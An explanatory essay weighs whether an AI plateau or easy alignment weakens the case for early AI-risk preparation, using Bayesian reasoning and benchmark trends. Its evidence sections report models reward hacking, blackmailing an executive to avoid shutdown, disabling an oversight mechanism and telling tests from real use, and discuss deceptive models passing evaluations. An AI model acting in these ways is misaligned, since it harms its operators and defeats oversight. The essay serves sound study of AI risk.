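# Would stalled AI progress or easy alignment weaken the case for preparing early?

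## What is the case for preparing early, and what could count against it?

Preparing early for dangerous AI means doing research, setting up monitoring, and creating rules and institutions before AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous. Supporters argue that this work takes years, and that if society waits for clear proof of danger, the proof may come too late to act on. Critics answer that no evidence could count against this argument, because its supporters can treat misbehavior by an AI system as confirming the danger and good behavior as a sign that the danger lies further ahead.

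Governments face the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to those risks.

The case for preparing early could weaken if AI systems stopped improving, if methods for shaping their behavior kept working, if developers found easy fixes for the faults that appear, or if AI capabilities grew slowly and visibly. Each of these bears on a different step of the argument.

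### How developers build and test AI systems

The systems at issue are general-purpose models, which write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Developers train these models rather than writing their behavior line by line. They start with a neural network, a program containing a very large number of adjustable values, and use a procedure called gradient descent to nudge those values repeatedly toward better output on the training data. Initial training on enormous amounts of data gives the model its general abilities. Further rounds, called post-training, refine it for particular tasks and shape how it responds to users.

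Alignment means getting such a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Misalignment can arise because training rewards what a developer can measure, which is not always what the developer wants. A model rewarded for pleasing its users may learn to flatter them, which is called sycophancy. If a model is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to pass them without solving the intended problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

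Developers and outside testers look for such faults by running evaluations, in which they give the model tasks, sometimes in staged scenarios, and record what it does. Evaluations are a main source of early warning, but they have become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

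Misuse is a danger too, even when a model does what its user wants. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was early preparation on a small scale, since the companies acted before anyone had demonstrated the harm.

### The lead-time argument

In its simplest form, the argument for preparing early compares the time it takes to build adequate safeguards (*L*) with the time between a clear warning and the danger itself (*W*). If people start only when the warning comes, they finish in time as long as *L* is no greater than *W*. Otherwise they finish late by *L* − *W*, so they need to start at least that much earlier. As a hypothetical example, if an inspection regime for AI takes six years to set up and the first unmistakable sign of danger comes two years before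 the danger, work has to begin at least four years before the sign appears.

Nobody knows how long *L* or *W* is, but preparation should start early if *L* may well exceed *W* and being late would do great harm. Even someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can accept this. Research done now shortens *L* by leaving less work to do when a warning comes, while monitoring lengthens *W* by bringing the warning earlier.

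Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gave a well-known version in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He was answering people who proposed to start later because they thought AI with the breadth of human intelligence was too far away for anyone to do useful work on it. He drew on experiments about how people react to signs of fire, in which students alone in a room responded 75% of the time but people in company held back for fear of looking foolish. As Grace (2021) restated it, his claim is that no future development in AI will prove the problem so clearly that everyone knows that everyone else knows, and alarm stops being embarrassing. On this view, *W* may be close to zero even if signs of danger accumulate for years, because those signs would never prompt people to act together.

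### Four premises and the observations that would weaken them

Comparing *L* with *W* matters only if there is a danger to prepare for. The full case therefore has four premises, each with an observation that would count against it.

| Premise | Observation that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capability may come fairly soon | A plateau in AI progress |
| Alignment may fail by default | Alignment methods that keep working |
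| Problems found late may be slow or costly to fix | Cheap fixes for misbehavior |
| Warning may be short or hard to read | Slow and visible growth in ability |

Bengio and colleagues consider three paths to 2030 plausible. AI progress could slow or level off, for instance because of a shortage of data or energy. It could continue at recent rates, or it could speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. The premise is only that dangerous capability has a real chance of arriving before safeguards are ready. A plateau, meaning a lasting fall in the rate at which the best systems improve, would reduce that chance, but one disappointing release would barely change it.

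Some versions of the premise about alignment are much stronger than others. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers train it. The lead-time argument needs only a real chance that present methods will stop working as systems grow more capable. Methods that hold up from one generation of models to the next would lower that chance. They would do less to prevent misuse, since a model that faithfully serves its user is no safer when that user intends harm.

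The usual examples of problems discovered too late come from engineering. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), describes Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that nobody could reach to repair after launch. Controllers lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterward was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted.

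Faults in an AI model are far easier to fix while it runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can retrain or withdraw it. The case for preparing early is strongest when the developer can no longer easily do this because outsiders have copied the model, hospitals or banks have come to depend on it, or it can resist correction. Easy fixes for present faults weaken the case to the extent that future faults will resemble present ones.

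In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that warnings may be hard to interpret. Models have already cheated on coding problems and, in laboratory scenarios, tried to blackmail their operators. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the public response as "a collective shrug", in part because each case was infrequent, contrived or possibly innocent. People might also draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could conclude that the world needs better AI for pandemic defense, and needs it sooner.

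They then compare two shocks and conclude that a shock helps only people who were ready for it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon did so. After COVID-19, by contrast, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted, although scientists were still debating whether a laboratory leak had started the pandemic. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* adds a political reason to prepare: a crisis makes new policy possible, and the policy adopted is often whichever one is ready and looks easy.

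The COVID example is also awkward for advocates of early preparation. Biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory leaks for years before 2020, but their preparation did not lead to a ban. To help, preparation has to include people with the authority to act, and involving them is harder than writing good proposals.

The pairs in the table overlap slightly. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that stalls, plateaus and uneven progress give AI systems more occasions to fail visibly before anyone loses control of them. A plateau would then both delay the danger and make a useful warning more likely. The premises about fixes and warning also depend on each other, because a fix that takes five years can be finished in time if the warning comes ten years ahead.

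### What the evidence can lower

Evidence against a premise of the case for preparing early can lower the probability of catastrophe, the urgency of preparing, or the value of a given measure, and often one changes without the others. A plateau in AI progress mainly lowers the urgency, though it also lowers the probability of catastrophe if people use the extra time well or if progress never resumes. Alignment methods that keep working lower the probability of catastrophe but don't change when AI becomes dangerously capable.

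Easy alignment or slow progress can weaken the case for some measures and strengthen it for others. If faults are easy to fix, there is less reason to halt development but more reason to collect incident reports, since a developer cannot fix a fault that nobody has reported. Slow, visible progress makes it less urgent to write detailed rules now, but it makes monitoring more valuable, because gradual warning signs help only those who are watching for them.

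Even a large fall in the probability of catastrophe may also leave the policy conclusion unchanged. A contributor to the forum LessWrong who signs as S.K. argues that it would be a mistake to build a superintelligence with an 80% chance of bringing about a utopia and a 20% chance of committing genocide. By that reasoning, a reader whose estimate of the risk fell from near-certainty to 20% would still oppose building it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would instead set priorities by the kind of evidence, putting "speculative" risks in a separate category and giving them less weight. AI Futures Project rejects that proposal in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

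### The charge that nothing could count against it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, state the critics' complaint most bluntly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that a prediction about superintelligence should follow from a theory with evidence behind it, though they agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence that already exists. If the theory predicts only what future superintelligent systems will do, and makes no testable predictions about earlier ones, they consider it "functionally unfalsifiable", because nothing observed in today's systems could show it to be wrong.

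Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate today's language models or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, and then claimed each time that their theory had been compatible with what happened all along. The book's supplement offers evidence from real models, including cheating on coding tasks and blackmail. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behavior is rare and looks human, whereas the theory predicts something alien. They also reject the idea that friendly models might be hiding hostile motives, and they expect gradual development to leave time to correct problems.

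The essay complains that the theory cannot be tested, but also that it has done badly in a test, since millions of people use AI every day and almost never catch it plotting to kill everyone, the behavior that, according to the essay, the theory "would most naturally predict". These complaints are consistent only if they describe a retreat from a version of the theory that present models contradict to one that present models cannot test. In a line-by-line reply to the essay, S.K. objects that the absence of attempts shows little, because no existing model could take over or survive independently of people. That may well be right, but S.K. thereby concedes that good behavior from present models was never going to be strong evidence on this point.

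Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) predates the essay and offers an answer to this kind of charge. Suppose one person thinks a coin is fair and another thinks it is certain to land heads. A single flip could refute the second person but not the first, and nobody takes this as a reason to believe that coins always land heads. It is convenient when a belief is easy to refute, he argues, but some true beliefs are not. In the same dialogue, a spokesman for an investment fund boasts that past investors got back 144% of their money after two years. An honest fund and a Ponzi scheme would both have made those payments, so the listener has to use what else is known about funds and fraudsters to judge which one it is.

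This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that a claim is false because it is hard to test. It is much weaker as support for the book's thesis, because both examples rely on knowledge we don't have about AI. Twenty flips would almost certainly show which view of the coin is right. People recognize a Ponzi scheme because they have seen many of them collapse, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. The philosopher of science John Norton takes a middle position in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*. He thinks falsifiability is a poor test of a theory and strength of evidence is a better one, but he allows that unfalsifiability may be a symptom of thin support or even of an effort to evade refutation.

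The charge applies less to the lead-time argument than to the book, in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict how machines that do not exist would behave. The lead-time argument depends on the pace of progress, the record of alignment methods, the cost of fixes and the clarity of warnings, all of which people can at least partly observe now. The charge would fully apply to someone who explained away the evidence on all four, whatever it showed.

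Barnett and colleagues do not oppose safety work as such. They write that models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them, and they call sycophancy and reward hacking "certainly concerning". In his forum posts, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett had earlier described the ease of aligning GPT-4 as significant evidence about smarter systems, while granting that it does not immediately imply they will be easy to align too. He is wary of heavy regulation and of delay. He thinks societies already tend to regulate new technologies too much and that slower progress would deny people now alive benefits as large as a cure for aging.

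## How much should one observation change the estimate of risk?

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how far an observation should move someone's estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

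The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. An observation that fits a theory perfectly is still no evidence for it if it fits the rival theory equally well.

### A worked example

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, meaning that present methods will stop working at some point as AI systems grow more capable. Developers are about to apply those methods to the next generation of models. This person thinks the methods have a 90% chance of working on that generation if alignment is easy and a 60% chance if it is hard, since a hard problem might not appear until a later generation.

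If the methods work, the likelihood ratio for "hard" is 60% divided by 90%, or 2/3. The odds of "hard" fall from 1:1 to 2:3, so its probability falls from 50% to 40%. If the methods fail, the ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4, and the probability rises from 50% to 80%.

Failure raises the estimate from 50% to 80%, while success lowers it only to 40%, because success was fairly likely either way. The overall chance of success is 75%, halfway between 90% and 60%. The average of the two updated estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50%, the same as the original estimate.

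The numbers are hypothetical, and the 60% matters most. Someone who thought a hard problem would almost always show up in the next generation might use 10% instead of 60%, and success would then cut the estimate from 50% to 10%. With 85%, success would cut it only to 49%. Two people can therefore agree on what happened, and on Bayes' rule, and still disagree about how much the result should lower the estimate. They can reveal this disagreement by writing down their probabilities before the test, as a few forecasters have done.

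### Conservation of expected evidence

The average returned to 50% for a general reason, which Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) derives in three lines. Let H be a claim and E an observation that may or may not occur. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it, so the probability of H is the sum of those two cases:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

Each case equals the chance of that outcome times the probability of H given that outcome:

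P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, so nobody can expect their estimate to rise on average. If one outcome would raise the estimate, the other must lower it, and the less likely outcome must change it more.

Yudkowsky's main example comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their accusers' reasoning. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a virtuous one, since witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Under the rule of conservation of expected evidence, anyone who counts a virtuous life as evidence of witchcraft has to count a wicked life as evidence against it.

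The same constraint applies to people who worry about AI. If they would raise their estimate of the risk when current methods fail on the next generation of models, they have to lower it when those methods succeed, though perhaps by much less. Some do not accept this. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) recalls someone worried about AI who said in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for being more worried, but only theoretical arguments for being less worried. Carlsmith, who also takes the risk seriously, replies that evidence does not work that way.

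The rule allows someone to predict which way their estimate will probably move, though it is often misread as forbidding this. Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) gives the example of a universal law that someone already mostly believes. Each day without a counterexample makes the law slightly more credible. The believer can confidently predict that small rise, which is balanced by a small chance that their confidence will collapse completely.

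Carlsmith uses the example of a boater on a river to show that a person can expect to grow more worried about something that will probably not happen. The boater thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill. The risk of death is therefore 8%. Before that point, the boater will pass a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign and the risk will rise to 10%, but a sign would reduce it to zero. A plateau in AI progress would be like the sign. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably survivable should expect to become a little more worried with each year that passes without a plateau.

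The rule also limits the chance a person can give to becoming much more worried. If an estimate has more than a 1 in *x* chance of growing *x*-fold, its average later value exceeds its present value, which breaks the rule. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% should therefore give no more than a 10% chance to that estimate ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to a figure of one in five million from the philosopher David Thorstad, who has since called it too generous and doubts that such estimates make sense at all. Someone who accepts that figure can give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. The limit is equally strict at the other end, where someone 99.99% confident of catastrophe can give at most a 1% chance to their confidence ever falling to 99%.

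Carlsmith found a related mistake in his own work. He had published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 alongside a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. These numbers implied that he would be about 92% confident of a good outcome once such systems existed. He expected to be much less confident than that, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

### Critics and demonstrations of misbehavior

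The rule applies to critics too, and the argument over a well-known blackmail experiment is a good test of it. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes giving the company's model, Claude, control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude tried to blackmail him. Fortune (2025) reported that leading models from five companies did the same in 79% to 96% of runs. In a harsher version, a model could let the executive die by canceling an emergency alert, a setup Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived".

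Fox Business reported in *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios* that David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, dismissed the study as irresponsible. Critics of such work often complain that researchers rewrite their prompts, perhaps hundreds of times, until a model misbehaves. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that the research is still useful because it aims to find out which situations lead to which actions.

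Critics of blackmail demonstrations complain that a determined researcher could get almost any model to attempt blackmail. Suppose a critic puts the chance of a successful demonstration at 98% if models have a dangerous tendency and 90% if they do not. A demonstration then multiplies the odds of the dangerous tendency by only 1.09 (the likelihood ratio), so the critic is right to be unimpressed. But if researchers searched equally hard and found nothing, the odds would fall to a fifth of what they were. A critic who gives demonstrations no weight has to set the ratio at exactly 1, which means a demonstration is equally likely whether or not models have the tendency. That critic also can't be reassured when a model declines to blackmail anyone in the same test.

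Demski suggests that readers can still use evidence that somebody went looking for. They should estimate how convincing they would expect it to be, given how hard people had searched, and respond to the difference between that and the actual evidence. A weaker case than expected should lower the estimate of risk, even if it looks damning. The same method applies when a developer selects favorable safety results for publication.

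In these disputes, it is hardest to estimate how often a harmless model would show the same behavior. Researchers measure this with control conditions, but *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) found too few of them in research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. The paper compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but researchers recorded such feats without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs.

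Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, review an AI experiment with a similar difficulty. Researchers told a model to achieve a goal, such as more efficient public transport, at all costs and added that nothing else mattered. The model then learned that its developers had a different goal, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. A model with hidden aims might do this, but so might one that took its instructions literally. Without a comparison, the likelihood ratio between these explanations could be anywhere from slightly above 1 to quite large. Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss the risk, but they think the methods are too weak to support strong claims in either direction.

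### When a deceptive system would also pass

A model with the goal of avoiding retraining would have a reason to behave well whenever it thought its developers were watching. If it could do so reliably, a deceptive model would be about as likely to pass a test as an honest one. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so a pass would barely change the estimated probability of deception. Models are getting better at telling tests from real use, which makes this kind of deception more feasible but does not show that any model practices it.

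Suppose the hard cases in the worked example are split into two equal groups. In one group, the faults tend to show in testing, so the methods appear to work with probability 30%. In the other, the model hides its faults, and the methods appear to work with probability 90%, the same as if alignment were easy. The average across the hard cases is still 60%.

| Possibility | Before the test | If the methods appear to work | If they fail |
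|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Hard, and faults show | 25% | 10% | 70% |
| Hard, and the model hides its faults | 25% | 30% | 10% |

Success still lowers the total probability of "hard" from 50% to 40%, but it raises the probability of hidden faults from 25% to 30% because the test has ruled out some competing explanations. So a worried observer can consistently say that good behavior makes deception somewhat more likely if they also accept that alignment as a whole now looks easier and that open failure would have made deception less likely, two conditions that Spee's accusers did not meet.

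Each further success changes the estimate less. In this example, the tests cannot distinguish "easy" from "hidden faults", so their odds stay at 2 to 1 however many tests the models pass. The total probability of "hard" can approach one third but never fall below it. Lowering it past that limit would take observations that a deceptive system would find difficult to imitate, such as its behavior in situations it does not recognize as tests.

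### Repeated successes

Even without deception, ten successes are rarely ten times as informative as one. If five successful tests were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2/3, together they would multiply the odds that alignment is hard by (2/3)⁵, or about 0.13, and lower a 50% estimate to 12%. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if, once we know whether alignment is easy or hard, the result of one test doesn't help predict the next.

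Tests of similar tasks don't meet that condition. A model that has just refused one hundred requests for help with a crime will very probably refuse the next, however models behave at higher levels of ability. The ratio for a second test should therefore use probabilities that take the first result into account. If, after one success, a near-copy of the test would succeed 98% of the time when alignment is easy and 96% when it is hard, the second success lowers the estimate only from 40% to 39.5%, so five such tests provide little more evidence than one.

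Repeated demonstrations of misbehavior have the same weakness. The blackmail test put models from five companies in the same scenario, and developers train such models in broadly similar ways on overlapping data. The models' similar behavior is good evidence that the problem was not limited to Claude. It adds much less evidence about what models do in ordinary work, because an unrealistic feature of the scenario would have affected all of them.

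### What a clean record can rule out

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula from medical research to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. If *n* patients have had an operation without the complication, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

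The formula gives the failure rate at which a record with no failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

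A model that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure probably fails less than 0.03% of the time under those conditions. That is a strong result for one conversation, but at ten million uses a day, a 0.03% failure rate would still mean 3,000 failures a day.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those of the test. If 300 operations on healthy young adults all succeed, that doesn't show that the risk to frail 80-year-olds is below 1%. Likewise, 10,000 clean tests of a model that could gain nothing by misbehaving don't limit how likely it is to misbehave when it has access to its own servers, and they are even weaker evidence about a more capable successor. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit but wouldn't extend it to other conditions.

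Using the upper limit as the best estimate is also a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this attempt at caution may backfire when the number is used in later calculations. If 20 safeguards have each passed 300 tests, giving each one the upper limit of 1% makes the chance that at least one fails about 18%. If instead every failure rate was equally likely before testing, the average estimate for each safeguard is 1 in 302, and the chance that at least one fails is about 6%. The paper recommends including whatever else is known and keeping the whole range of possible rates, an approach it calls "candid" rather than conservative. This advice is harder to follow for AI than for surgery because people disagree so widely about what else is known.

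### Evidence for and evidence against

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes stating two other quantities, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

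Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the belief in rolling a star is 1/6, and at most four could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. A person asked for a probability might answer 1/3, based on the visible sides. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides and would disappear if someone looked at them.

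New evidence can change one measure without changing the other. If a fourth side turns out to have a star, belief rises to 2/6 and plausibility stays at 4/6, while if it is blank, belief stays at 1/6 and plausibility falls to 3/6. An AI test that a deceptive system would pass as easily as an honest one is like a second look at a side already seen. It changes neither measure, so the gap between them still shows how much is unknown, which a single revised percentage would hide.

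The same approach can show where a disagreement lies. Lohn discusses a study in which a concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a skeptical group put it at 0.1%. In principle, both groups could have a belief of only 0.05%. The skeptics would then have strong evidence against catastrophe, while the concerned group would have almost no evidence in either direction. Nobody asked the groups the questions that would settle this, but Lohn thinks it more likely that their beliefs differed too.

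These measures have their own problems. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for a claim by the total evidence for and against it, so 0.1% for and 0.3% against gives 25%, even though the remaining 99.6% is ignorance. Methods for combining experts' estimates also give different results. If one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Another counts the experts' disagreement as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn concedes that this is an important shortcoming and that the inputs are still attempts to quantify something nobody can know.

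Plausibility is also close to 100% for any claim that nobody has studied, so a government that acted on plausibility alone would have to prepare for a great many things. How much to prepare depends on costs that neither measure includes. Lohn recommends only that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur and, separately, that it will not.

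## Have AI capability gains stalled, and what would a real stall show?

AI capability gains have not stalled. Commentators announced a plateau in late 2024 and again in August 2025, but both times the best systems kept improving quickly. The best systems still fall short of skilled people at work that requires judgment, and the supply of new computing power is growing more slowly than it did in 2023.

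### Four kinds of slowdown

People who say AI has hit a wall may mean that the supply of computing power is growing more slowly because chips, electricity or money are running short. They may mean that scores on some test have stopped rising, or that models score higher without becoming much more useful to the people who use them. Or they may mean that the method of training large models no longer produces better systems, however much developers spend on it.

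A lasting failure of the whole method would weaken the case for early preparation the most. The other slowdowns matter mainly as possible signs of that failure, and each can happen while the best systems keep improving.

### How a worn-out test can look like a plateau

Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount with every generation. On a typical test, its score might go from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 even though progress is steady, because fewer questions are left to get right.

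SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, has reached that stage. It gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on its code. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.5%, according to Tech Jack Solutions, so a later model could gain at most 4.5 points. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

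Harder tests still leave room for higher scores, and the same model scored only 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond. But models soon approach the maximum score on new tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a system learns its way around unfamiliar environments. With scores this high, later models can show almost no improvement on either test.

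Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets around this by combining many tests. For its mathematics index it estimates the chance that a model solves a question as

chance of success = σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A question that every model solves no longer helps to rank them, but harder questions do, so *θ* can keep rising after every model solves the easy ones. The broader Epoch Capabilities Index also puts models on a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

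### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that leading developers were getting smaller gains from larger initial training runs. The main example was OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, which came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, below the 142.7 scored by OpenAI's o1, which was released two months earlier.

So the reports had a point about initial training, but o1 had improved in another way. It was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. AI can keep improving when gains from one part of training slow, as long as another part takes over.

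According to later measurements, AI progress sped up in the same year as the reports. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that a separate measure based on task length began rising 40% faster that October.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted scores not used to fit it. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described three of the measures best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, from a test that allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had not concentrated on that setup. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement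 learning is easiest to apply, so they may overstate how much progress had sped up in other areas.

The same data show an earlier lull that looks more like a plateau than anything since. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. The estimates for models from that period are uncertain by several points, but anyone who declared a lasting stall at the end of 2023 would have done so just before the fastest growth on record.

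### GPT-5 and the reaction in Washington

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many users were disappointed. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* disputed what it described as a growing media consensus that AI progress had stalled. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that his company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work. By late August he was calling the term unhelpful, Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*.

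Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI, wrote two days after the release that "Doomer narratives were wrong". The longer text in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) gives his reasons. He wrote that pessimists had predicted the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent, but that instead the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He granted that the models were improving strongly and that the situation could change.

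Sacks's evidence bears on whether one company will pull far ahead, not on whether the field has stalled. Five companies that keep overtaking one another could all reach a dangerous level within months. Models in August 2025 also could not yet do most AI research by themselves, which is the point at which most rapid take-off scenarios begin. Close competition before that point was likely whether or not those scenarios are right, so Sacks should have changed his estimate only a little.

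Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers might come to believe AI progress was slowing and feel less urgency about preparing. It blamed the model's name, and suggested that OpenAI might have avoided the bad headlines by giving that name to o3, the strong reasoning model it had released that April. People compared GPT-5 with o3, which was less than four months old, rather than with GPT-4, which it beat by 24 points on Epoch's index.

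GPT-5 scored 150.0, almost exactly the 150.1 that the trend for reasoning models gives for its release date. But it came out so soon after o3 that its score could hardly have settled whether progress had slowed. Between the two releases, the record should have risen by about 4.3 points at the reasoning models' pace of 14 points a year, or by about 1.9 at the older pace of 6 points a year. It rose by 2.9, nearly halfway between, so the result was about as likely with a slowdown as without one.

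A release also reflects what a company chooses to sell. A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggested that OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to match its competitors' models while being as small as possible, to save on running costs. If so, GPT-5 was less capable than the best model OpenAI could have built. Concluding from a plateau in released models that AI itself has plateaued would therefore require some evidence from inside the companies.

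### The record since then

The reasoning-model trend has held since GPT-5, and the latest record is well above it.

| Model | Release | Score on Epoch's index | Trend for that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
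| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

Epoch fitted the trend to data from before September 2026, so the last figure in the table is an extrapolation. The 90% range for a new record in mid-November was about 164 to 174, so Claude Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but "just one data point".

The lower edge of the same range, about 3.5 points below the trend, gives a rough idea of how quickly a real slowdown would show. If growth fell from 14 points a year back to 6, new models would drop below the range after about five months. If growth stopped, they would do so after about three. One low score could be bad luck, but several in a row over a year, on tests where higher scores were still possible, would be hard to explain without a plateau. In the summer of 2026, no model beat Claude Fable 5 for nearly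 three months, and by early September the record was almost 3 points below the trend, but GPT-6 Astra then scored 169.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can finish. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has a model try the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

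GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures task difficulty and doesn't mean the model works alone for two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

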